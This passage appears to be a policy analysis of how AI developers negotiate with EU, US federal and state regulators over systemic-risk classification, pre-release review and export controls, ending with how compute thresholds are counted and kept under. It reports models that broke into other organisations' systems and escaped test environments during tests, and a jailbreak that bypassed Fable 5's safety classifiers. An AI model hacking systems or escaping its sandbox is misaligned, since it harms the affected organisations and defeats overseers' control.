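The stricter duties apply as soon as a model meets the threshold condition, without any official having to decide that they do. The company itself estimates whether its model is above the threshold, under counting rules that leave some room for judgement. If it fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can designate the model and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties then date back to when the model met the condition.

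Suppose the company notifies in March, starts training in April and decides in May to drop the 0.9 trillion tokens after all. Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notification. Presumably the company would tell the AI Office about the smaller run, and the presumption would no longer apply. Officials could not insist on the larger run, though they could still consider designating the smaller model.

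### What can rebut the presumption

The company can instead train as planned and argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence. It might argue that the model lacks the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, or concede that the model has them but argue that it is harmless anyway.

The Commission wants providers to support the argument about capabilities with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects what the model can do, such as its architecture, the selection of its training data and the tools it will use. Officials then assess whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard. They also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

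A company that is 5 percent over the compute threshold therefore has a decent case for rebuttal. The case improves with time, because the capability standard moves with the best models while the compute threshold stays the same until somebody amends it. The legislators expected rebuttals to be exceptional, but they could become quite common.

A provider is much less likely to succeed in arguing that a capable model is harmless if the argument relies on safeguards. The European Commission writes that mitigations, whether in place or planned, are "not suitable grounds" for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class. The provider can count them towards its duty to reduce the risk, but they do not remove that duty. The Court of Justice took much the same view of protective measures in *People Over Wind*.

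This seems right for a filter that blocks dangerous answers, since the company could switch it off in an afternoon. Changes to the model itself are harder to judge. Suppose the company removes virology papers from the training data, and the model never learns to help anyone make a pathogen. The Commission asks about data selection because it affects capabilities, so the company can put the deletion in its file. But the legal standard is the general level of the most advanced models, and a model that is at the frontier in everything except virology would probably still meet it. The company would have reduced one of the worst risks but barely helped its case on classification. It would help its case much more by building a model that is mediocre at everything, which would also lower risk but sacrifice far more usefulness than necessary.

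A provider might contest this reading. Article 52 refers to the model's "specific characteristics" and does not mention safeguards. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that had built a safeguard permanently into its model would have an arguable case.

If the Commission intends to reject a rebuttal, it first sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider can see the file and reply. This step would suit bargaining, because the provider learns what officials doubt and can return with better tests or a changed plan. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, but the provider keeps all its duties in the meantime, so a delay hurts the provider without reducing public protection.

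If the Commission accepts a provider's rebuttal, the systemic-risk obligations stop applying to the model on the day the provider is notified of the decision. If the facts change substantially, or the Commission relied on seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, the provider must notify again, and the Commission can turn the acceptance into a rejection. The Commission can also designate the model later on other grounds.

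A provider whose model led the field in 2025 has no obvious way to argue in 2027 that the model has become ordinary. A provider presents its arguments "with its notification", and the later reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII.

### Designation and what could be traded for it

The Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The Commission does not have to act on the alert, but the procedure lets people outside the AI Office flag a model that officials have let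 pass.

The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users, but not its safeguards. The Commission "may" designate a model but is not required to, so designation is where a Canadian-style deal would be easiest. A company with a strong model at 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP could offer outside testing, or remove the model's access to some tool, and officials could decide to leave it alone. The offer could take the form of signing up to the systemic-risk commitments in the EU's code of practice, a set of measures that companies can sign to show compliance, because providers below the threshold may volunteer for them. Article 52 neither forbids such an understanding nor requires anyone to record it, and there is no public sign that one exists.

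A provider can ask the Commission for reassessment six months after designation. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission "may decide" to reassess. If the Commission reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

A redesign could give a provider the new reason it needs to request reassessment. If the provider removes the tools that raised concern about its model, or the model's registered business users in the Union fall below 10,000, the facts relevant to at least one designation criterion have changed. The guidelines exclude safeguards as grounds for a rebuttal but do not repeat the exclusion for reassessment, so a designated provider would probably cite them in its request.

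### Talking to the AI Office during training

The AI Act has no separate article on informal contact, but the European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" while a model is in training, partly to help providers comply and partly to help them reach the market on time. On its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the Commission says it expects providers of newer models to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff. It says companies that expect difficulty meeting their obligations should come forward, and it promises particular consideration to those releasing their first systemic-risk model.

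Companies benefit from cooperating. If a company signs the code of practice, the Commission concentrates on whether it follows the code. Companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August 2026 was "very cooperative". He has an interest in good relations with the office, but he also saw the contacts himself.

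There is a further hint in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. When formal requests began, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the office's informal compliance dialogues. So the dialogues exist, and joining one may have spared some companies a formal request. (Publishing the summary may have done so too, and the two effects are impossible to separate from outside.)

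The Act and the guidelines don't provide for a decision confirming that a model is below the threshold. If the invented company asks whether its count of 9.96 × 10^24 is correct, an official may well tell it. But EU courts sometimes protect people who relied on precise and unconditional assurances from an authority, so a careful official has a reason not to put any in writing.

As in Canada, officials can suggest a change while it is still easy to make, but no rule requires either side to record what changed or why.

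### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The Act also provides for a more formal conversation, called a structured dialogue. The AI Office may open one before it requests information (Article 91), before it requests access to a model (Article 92), or before the Commission requests measures from the provider (Article 93). Those measures range from better mitigation to withdrawing the model from the market.

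Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to ten years in all, so a provider cannot use the talks to let the deadline pass. The regulation also strengthens the officials' position by allowing the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement.

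During a dialogue about measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model may offer commitments to reduce the risk. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can make these binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Suppose the AI Office tests a model and finds it alarmingly good at breaking into networks. The provider offers to limit that ability to vetted security firms, log their use and pay for outside tests twice a year. If the Commission accepts, it closes the matter without ordering measures of its own.

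This is negotiated redesign that ends a review early. Unlike with the Canadian letters, the model stays in the systemic-risk class, and the provider takes on the commitments in addition to its ordinary duties.

The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the Commission relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider simply for breaking a commitment. The grounds for fines in Article 101 include failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but they do not name broken commitments.

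Outsiders have little say. If a downstream provider (a company that builds products on the model) started the case with a complaint, the Commission must hear its views before closing proceedings. The regulation gives nobody else that right. Because the Commission can use its Article 93 powers before it opens proceedings, it could apparently accept commitments at that stage without having to hear the complainant.

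### How close these come to an advisory letter

| Step | Written outcome | Binding | Public | Challenge in court | If the facts change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contact during training | None required | No | No | Hardly possible | No rule |
| Accepted rebuttal | Decision with reasons | Yes | No duty to publish | Hard for outsiders | Provider must notify again; Commission can reverse it |
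| Designation lifted after reassessment | Decision | Yes | Model should leave the public list | Hard for outsiders | Commission can designate again |
| Structured dialogue | None required | No | No duty to publish | Hardly possible | No rule |
| Accepted commitments | Decision | Yes, on the provider | No duty in Article 93 | Hard for outsiders | Commission can reopen the case |

An accepted rebuttal comes closest. It gives a provider written confirmation that the stricter duties do not apply, and it improves on the Canadian letters by giving reasons and obliging the provider to report changes. Outsiders learn much less from it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. The list omits both models with successful rebuttals and models that never reached the threshold, so readers cannot tell them apart. Anyone can request the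 decision under the EU's access-to-documents rules, but those rules have exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

A provider can challenge the rejection of its rebuttal in the EU courts. An accepted rebuttal has legal effect, unlike the letter that Cassiar Watch challenged, but a campaign group that objects to the acceptance would have to show that the decision concerns it directly and individually, which such groups rarely manage.

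### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to rule on rebuttals and designate models since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. Sixteen months later, there is no public record of any rebuttal, designation or binding commitment, and no public count of notifications. The list of systemic-risk models does not appear to have been published either. Providers file notifications and reassessment requests through a confidential channel, so they may have submitted rebuttals that are not public.

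The Commission's visible activity consists of asking providers questions. In late July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) cites officials who said that both companies had told the Commission before going public. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an official who promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers, while civil-society groups pressed the Commission to use its new powers early.

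The first formal requests followed in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq. One set of questions covered copyright and training data, and a second covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* without naming the companies.

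On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen said it had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices, according to a spokesperson cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). A provider can use its answer to present changes it has already made, and perhaps avoid an order to make them.

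Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Any case may begin with a dispute over what the Act covers. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that it generally does not cover testing before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's view that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

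These cases concern how companies manage risk, and none of the public requests depends on whether a model was above or below a threshold. But the cases are relevant to how well the Commission could check a rebuttal. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society organisations and several researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, the two things a provider would submit to get its model out of the systemic-risk class.

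The Commission has strong legal powers to test models. When it evaluates a model under Article 92, it can demand access to the weights (the trained parameters), the source code and the hosting infrastructure, and can have the provider stop logging what the evaluators do. But the Act provides for these evaluations to check compliance and investigate systemic risks, and Article 52 does not require officials to test a model before accepting that it is less capable than its compute suggests.

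## How model releases are negotiated in the United States

American officials have more discretion than the AI Office because almost no procedures govern what they may ask of a developer. In the summer of 2026 they negotiated with Anthropic, and then with OpenAI, over when each company could offer a new model, to whom and with what safeguards. Both companies changed their plans. Neither was trying to stay below a threshold, since the federal threshold was not due until August and is classified.

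### What section 3 of the order provides

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which seeks 30-day government access to frontier models. In April, an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early unsigned draft would have made government vetting mandatory. Trump also abandoned a draft in May that would have given the government 90 days with each model instead of 30.

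Under Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, sets the classified threshold after consulting other security and science officials. A developer that takes part in the voluntary framework can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can help officials choose the "trusted partners" that get the model after the government has had up to 30 days to review it. If the partners then have the model for two weeks before the public does, the government may first see it 44 days before launch.

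If negotiated redesign happens at all, it would be when a developer asks whether its model is covered. Suppose a developer learns halfway through training that its model is likely to be covered, removes attack code from the remaining data, and asks again. The order neither provides for a second question nor rules one out, and officials don't have to answer in writing. The developer also can't work out the answer alone, as the invented European company could with a calculator. hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that, because the benchmark is classified, a company learns whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government.

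On paper, though, a developer has little reason to redesign a model to escape this review, because it can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists voluntary participation among the possible gaps in coverage, along with narrow criteria and a review too short to find the risks.

The clause against mandatory licensing protects developers less than it seems to. It covers only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Section 5 also gives nobody the right to enforce the order in court. So a company could cooperate fully with the voluntary framework and still receive a binding order under another law. Anthropic received a binding order ten days after the signing, before the framework existed.

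### Fable 5 leaves the market

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for dangerous cyber help.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

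On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg report, notes that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

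Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a transparent process set by statute. But the company objects that a narrow jailbreak does not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argues that applying that standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases.

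The two sides seem to have been describing different flaws. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its mistakes. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that the technique unlocked Fable 5's unrestricted abilities, including finding zero-days and writing working attacks on them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later acknowledged that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It added that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The government published no tests of its own, so the only tests available to outsiders are Anthropic's.

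### The legal basis of the June letter

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that particular exports need a licence. Lutnick relied on a statute about emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown calls two parts of this legal theory novel. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also treated giving someone remote access to a model as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not one. A bill to extend export controls to remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

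Those three opinions closely resemble the Canadian letters of advice. Companies had relied on the opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on a theory that contradicted them. A company that redesigns a product to fit an advisory letter also risks the regulator departing from its advice, unless the law binds the regulator to that letter.

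An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also questions the letter, arguing that it targeted the models themselves without identifying any controlled items that their outputs would reveal. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about the action's wider implications for American AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the directive set aside. Commerce had withdrawn the controls by the end of June, which probably left a court with little to decide.

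### What Anthropic changed to get the model back

The talks began within days, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, took part in the later negotiations with Lutnick and other senior officials. Fortune (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once the government's security concerns had been addressed.

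The jailbreak was only one of those concerns. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Limiting access to a list of approved customers addresses that concern in a way that a better classifier would not.

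Lutnick approved such a list on 26 June. His letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, which Semafor reported were more than 100 American companies and agencies. Anthropic could also give the model to those organisations' foreign employees and its own. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

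For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. However, the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

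The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes the safety gain hard to judge. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If the company is right about that, a blocked request may go to a model that can fulfil it, unless that model's own safeguards stop it. On the company's account, the new classifier removed very little danger because there was little to remove. If officials were right that the jailbreak exposed more, the classifier removed more danger, though it targeted one known technique.

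Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to future models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It committed to reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, setting aside staff and computing for joint research, and working towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. The early-access promise is itself a small review trigger, and Anthropic apparently decides when a model meets it.

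On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that the models no longer needed an export licence. DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed. In a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick described the two weeks of work as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Users regained access on 1 July.

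### Why this was not avoidance of a threshold

Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when Commerce intervened. Lutnick's letter named the two models and set no score or compute threshold, so Anthropic could not have stayed outside the rule by making Fable 5 slightly smaller or weaker. The new classifier came later, as part of a settlement. Shell, by contrast, moved its road repairs out of the river before anyone had required an authorisation.

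The outcome is still a negotiated redesign of the kind that ends a regulator's intervention early. It resembles the binding commitments that the European Commission can accept under Article 93, though fewer rules govern it. The 30 June letter also works much like an advisory letter, since it told the company that it needed no licence for a product it had changed. It improved on the letter Shell received in at least one way, by recording commitments that the department could use as grounds for acting again. But Commerce did not say publicly what would count as a breach, and outsiders learned the terms from journalists who had seen the letter.

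A written standard might have settled the matter before anyone shut anything down. Anthropic has started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work. Officials might have scored it differently, but they and the company would at least have been using the same criteria.

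Mayer Brown suggests instead that once Commerce has worked out which technical features concern it, it could publish a control in an existing holding category of the export rules. Developers would then know the threshold and could design models to stay below it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the twenty customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch. The model has three versions, of which Sol is the most powerful. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the release, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June.

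On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer.

OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it accepted the limit as the quickest way to a broad release, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. It also argues that Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a full working one on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "critical" cyber level in its own safety policy,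 but the government still made its request.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI's staff held further meetings with officials. On 7 July the administration gave the company what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a "green light". On 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began, OpenAI released all three versions broadly, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports.

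Officials and OpenAI negotiated over who could use GPT-5.6 and how soon. There is no public sign that officials also asked OpenAI to change the model. A preview of this kind can lower risk for a while, since twenty known customers are easier to watch than the public and testers have time to find faults. After the preview ends, any lasting benefit comes from what OpenAI fixed during it. OpenAI said it would use feedback from the preview to improve its safeguards, but nobody outside the talks can tell which fixes, if any, the government asked for.

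### What is known of the August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it declined to publish the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Officials went through the text with a larger group of companies on 4 August. Because the text is unpublished, everything known about its contents comes from people who were briefed on it or from reporters who spoke to them.

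The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop*, an article on those August meetings. Its sources said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. In a closed model, the developer keeps the trained weights to itself. The framework reportedly has no clear definition of "state of the art" or of a national security risk. (The effect of leaving out open models depends on how companies choose to release theirs, a route to avoidance in its own right.)

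If that account is right, the framework is surprisingly loose compared with the order. The order called for a measured level of cyber skill, although the number is secret. But whether a model is state of the art depends on its competitors and on which test someone chooses. Officials would therefore have a great deal of discretion, and a developer could plausibly argue that its model was not state of the art.

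During the 30 days, the model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and several agencies would review it. Employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop or limit their use of the model during the review. Companies increasingly use new models internally before selling them, so a month without the model could disrupt their work and give them a reason to avoid being covered.

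Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which limits what can be redesigned. The developer of a finished model can add a classifier, restrict its customers or delay the launch, but what the model has learned is expensive to change. Canadian biologists, by contrast, could move a road while it was still on paper. A government that first sees a model a few weeks before launch will mostly bargain over safeguards and access, as happened with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

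CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found the same on 13 October. As of early December, there is no public record of its release. The NSA director has not publicly designated any model as covered or publicly told a developer that its model is not covered, but may well have made such decisions privately. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes reports that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models.

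### Whether this is licensing under another name

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the United States has a de facto licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The government disclaimed any power to license models, then took one off the market ten days later. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to a limit it disliked, knowing what had happened to its competitor, and officials then gave it permission to launch. Each step has its own explanation, but Conner believes that together they create a system in which a developer needs the government's consent. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who also speaks of a "de facto licensing regime."

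De Mooy criticizes the secrecy but points out that an executive order cannot create a mandatory regime without a statute, and that pre-release security review is reasonable in principle. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. The controls on Anthropic lasted eighteen days, and there has been no comparable public case since July.

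The label seems right for the weeks between 12 June and 9 July, when two companies could not offer a model as they wished until an official agreed. They lacked the protections that make an ordinary licence tolerable, such as published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. De Mooy asks for all four, and adds that a model should be released by default when the deadline passes. The order's "up to thirty days" doesn't specify when the period starts, whether officials can extend it or what happens when it ends.

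After August, the answer depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Anthropic reportedly refused a request in June and received a binding order, which is the best evidence that refusing has consequences. But the company was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, so its experience may not predict how officials would treat a developer on better terms with them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned of such unequal treatment, saying officials could use their control over early access against companies in conflict with the administration.

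### Who gains from the secrecy

In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and the companies that had read the rules were large. Those companies can plan their tests, launch dates and perhaps the models themselves around what officials will examine, while smaller competitors have to guess.

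The advantage is probably real but limited. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, so they would have no review to prepare for. Nolan mentions the argument that this could help companies trying to catch up. She also reports the opposite worry that customers will prefer closed models with a kind of government approval, which developers of open models may have no way to get. It is too early to know which effect will be larger, because that depends on whether buyers come to treat the review as a mark of quality.

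The list of trusted partners may matter more. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had approved access in the summer, chosen by criteria that nobody has published. A security firm on the list could use Mythos 5 several days before an unlisted competitor could use even the more restricted Fable 5.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends confidentiality, arguing that the government wants a head start on what is coming and that early knowledge of new cyber abilities is worth keeping private. The writer suspects that officials have little to hide so far, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. A White House official gave Axios a simpler reason for confidentiality, saying that information can be unclassified without the government having to "broadcast" it.

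The security argument for secrecy is persuasive for test questions, which developers could otherwise game, and for flaws that testers find in real software, which attackers could use. It is much weaker for the definition of a covered model and for the length and outcome of a review. De Mooy points to export rules that for decades stated the encryption strength, in bits, at which a product needed permission, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Whether to publish an exact threshold that developers could then design around is a harder question about threshold design in general.

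### The White House Accord

In the autumn the administration moved towards company self-policing. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement with four layers of controls and audits.

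As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and to make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of independent directors oversees both.

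The administration and the companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

The Accord has no threshold. It applies to its signatories whatever the size of their next model, so a developer can't escape it by shrinking a training run. A developer can decline to sign, though, and a signatory that breaks its promises faces no legal penalty. The audit differs from the review in Executive Order 14409 because the company hires an auditor to check whether the company's controls work as intended, and the government does not have to see the model. A separate interagency group, the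 Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

### What state officials can agree to

Officials in California, New York and Illinois have far less to bargain with, because they don't approve models before release. A developer might still want a waiver from them, a more convenient timetable or a ruling that it is below a threshold.

None of the three AI laws appears to set up a procedure for rulings, but general administrative law provides limited ways to get one. In New York, anyone can petition an agency for a declaratory ruling on how a statute it enforces applies to particular facts, and the ruling binds the agency unless a court overturns it. Illinois lets its agencies create a similar procedure by rule. California also has declaratory decisions, but it is unclear who would issue one under SB 53, since the Office of Emergency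 Services mainly receives reports and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The Attorney General issues formal opinions to public officials, not to companies.

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services therefore seems the most likely source of an American letter of advice on AI. The office could confirm that a planned training run of 9 × 10^25 operations is below 10^26, or that a developer's revenue is below $500 million, but there would be little to negotiate because offering better safeguards would not change either number.

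In California, a large developer hardly needs the state's agreement on when to submit its summaries of internal-use risk, which are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. It cannot choose its own schedule for incident reports. However, the Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal standard as a substitute for the state's incident reporting, and a developer that declares it will follow that standard then meets the state duty by doing so. Every developer can use this option, so it is not a waiver for one company in return for redesigning its model. It is also hard to see how the office could recognise a federal framework that it cannot publish.

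None of the three laws seems to let an official excuse a developer from its duties because the developer has made a model safer. The attorneys general can decline to sue, or settle on terms that include changes to a company's practices, but only after a suspected breach. There is no public record of a ruling or settlement under California's law, the only one of the three in force.

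## Keeping a training run below a compute threshold

A developer can stay below a compute threshold without anyone else's agreement. It decides how large a model to train and on how much text, and it is usually the one that counts the compute used. A threshold works only to the extent that the counted compute reflects what the model can do, and several ordinary techniques improve a model while adding little to the count.

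### Estimating the compute of a run

Developers usually write the rule of six operations per parameter per token as

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that work on each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model reads a token, and about four more when the training program works backwards through the model to adjust it.

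Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens. The run comes to

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12) = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU threshold. With 8 trillion tokens it comes to 9.6 × 10^24, which is below. The company then trains the finished model further on problems in mathematics and programming, and this stage takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The cumulative total is now 1.04 × 10^25, so the model is over the threshold again. To leave room for the later stage, the company would have had to stop the main run at about 7.7 trillion tokens.

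The European Commission considers everything a provider does to a model after the main run starts to be part of the same model, even after release. Recital 111 of the AI Act mentions only methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a company that ran the mathematics stage a year after release might argue that the stage doesn't count. The Commission evidently disagrees, since it tells providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's life.

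The formula is simplest for a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, whereas a sparse model uses only some of them. If a sparse model has a trillion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, training it on 9 trillion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all trillion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25. The Commission states the formula with total parameters, but only for dense models. Its more general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which gives the lower figure. So a developer can train a very large model and stay far below the threshold by choosing a sparse design, though most developers would choose one anyway to save money.

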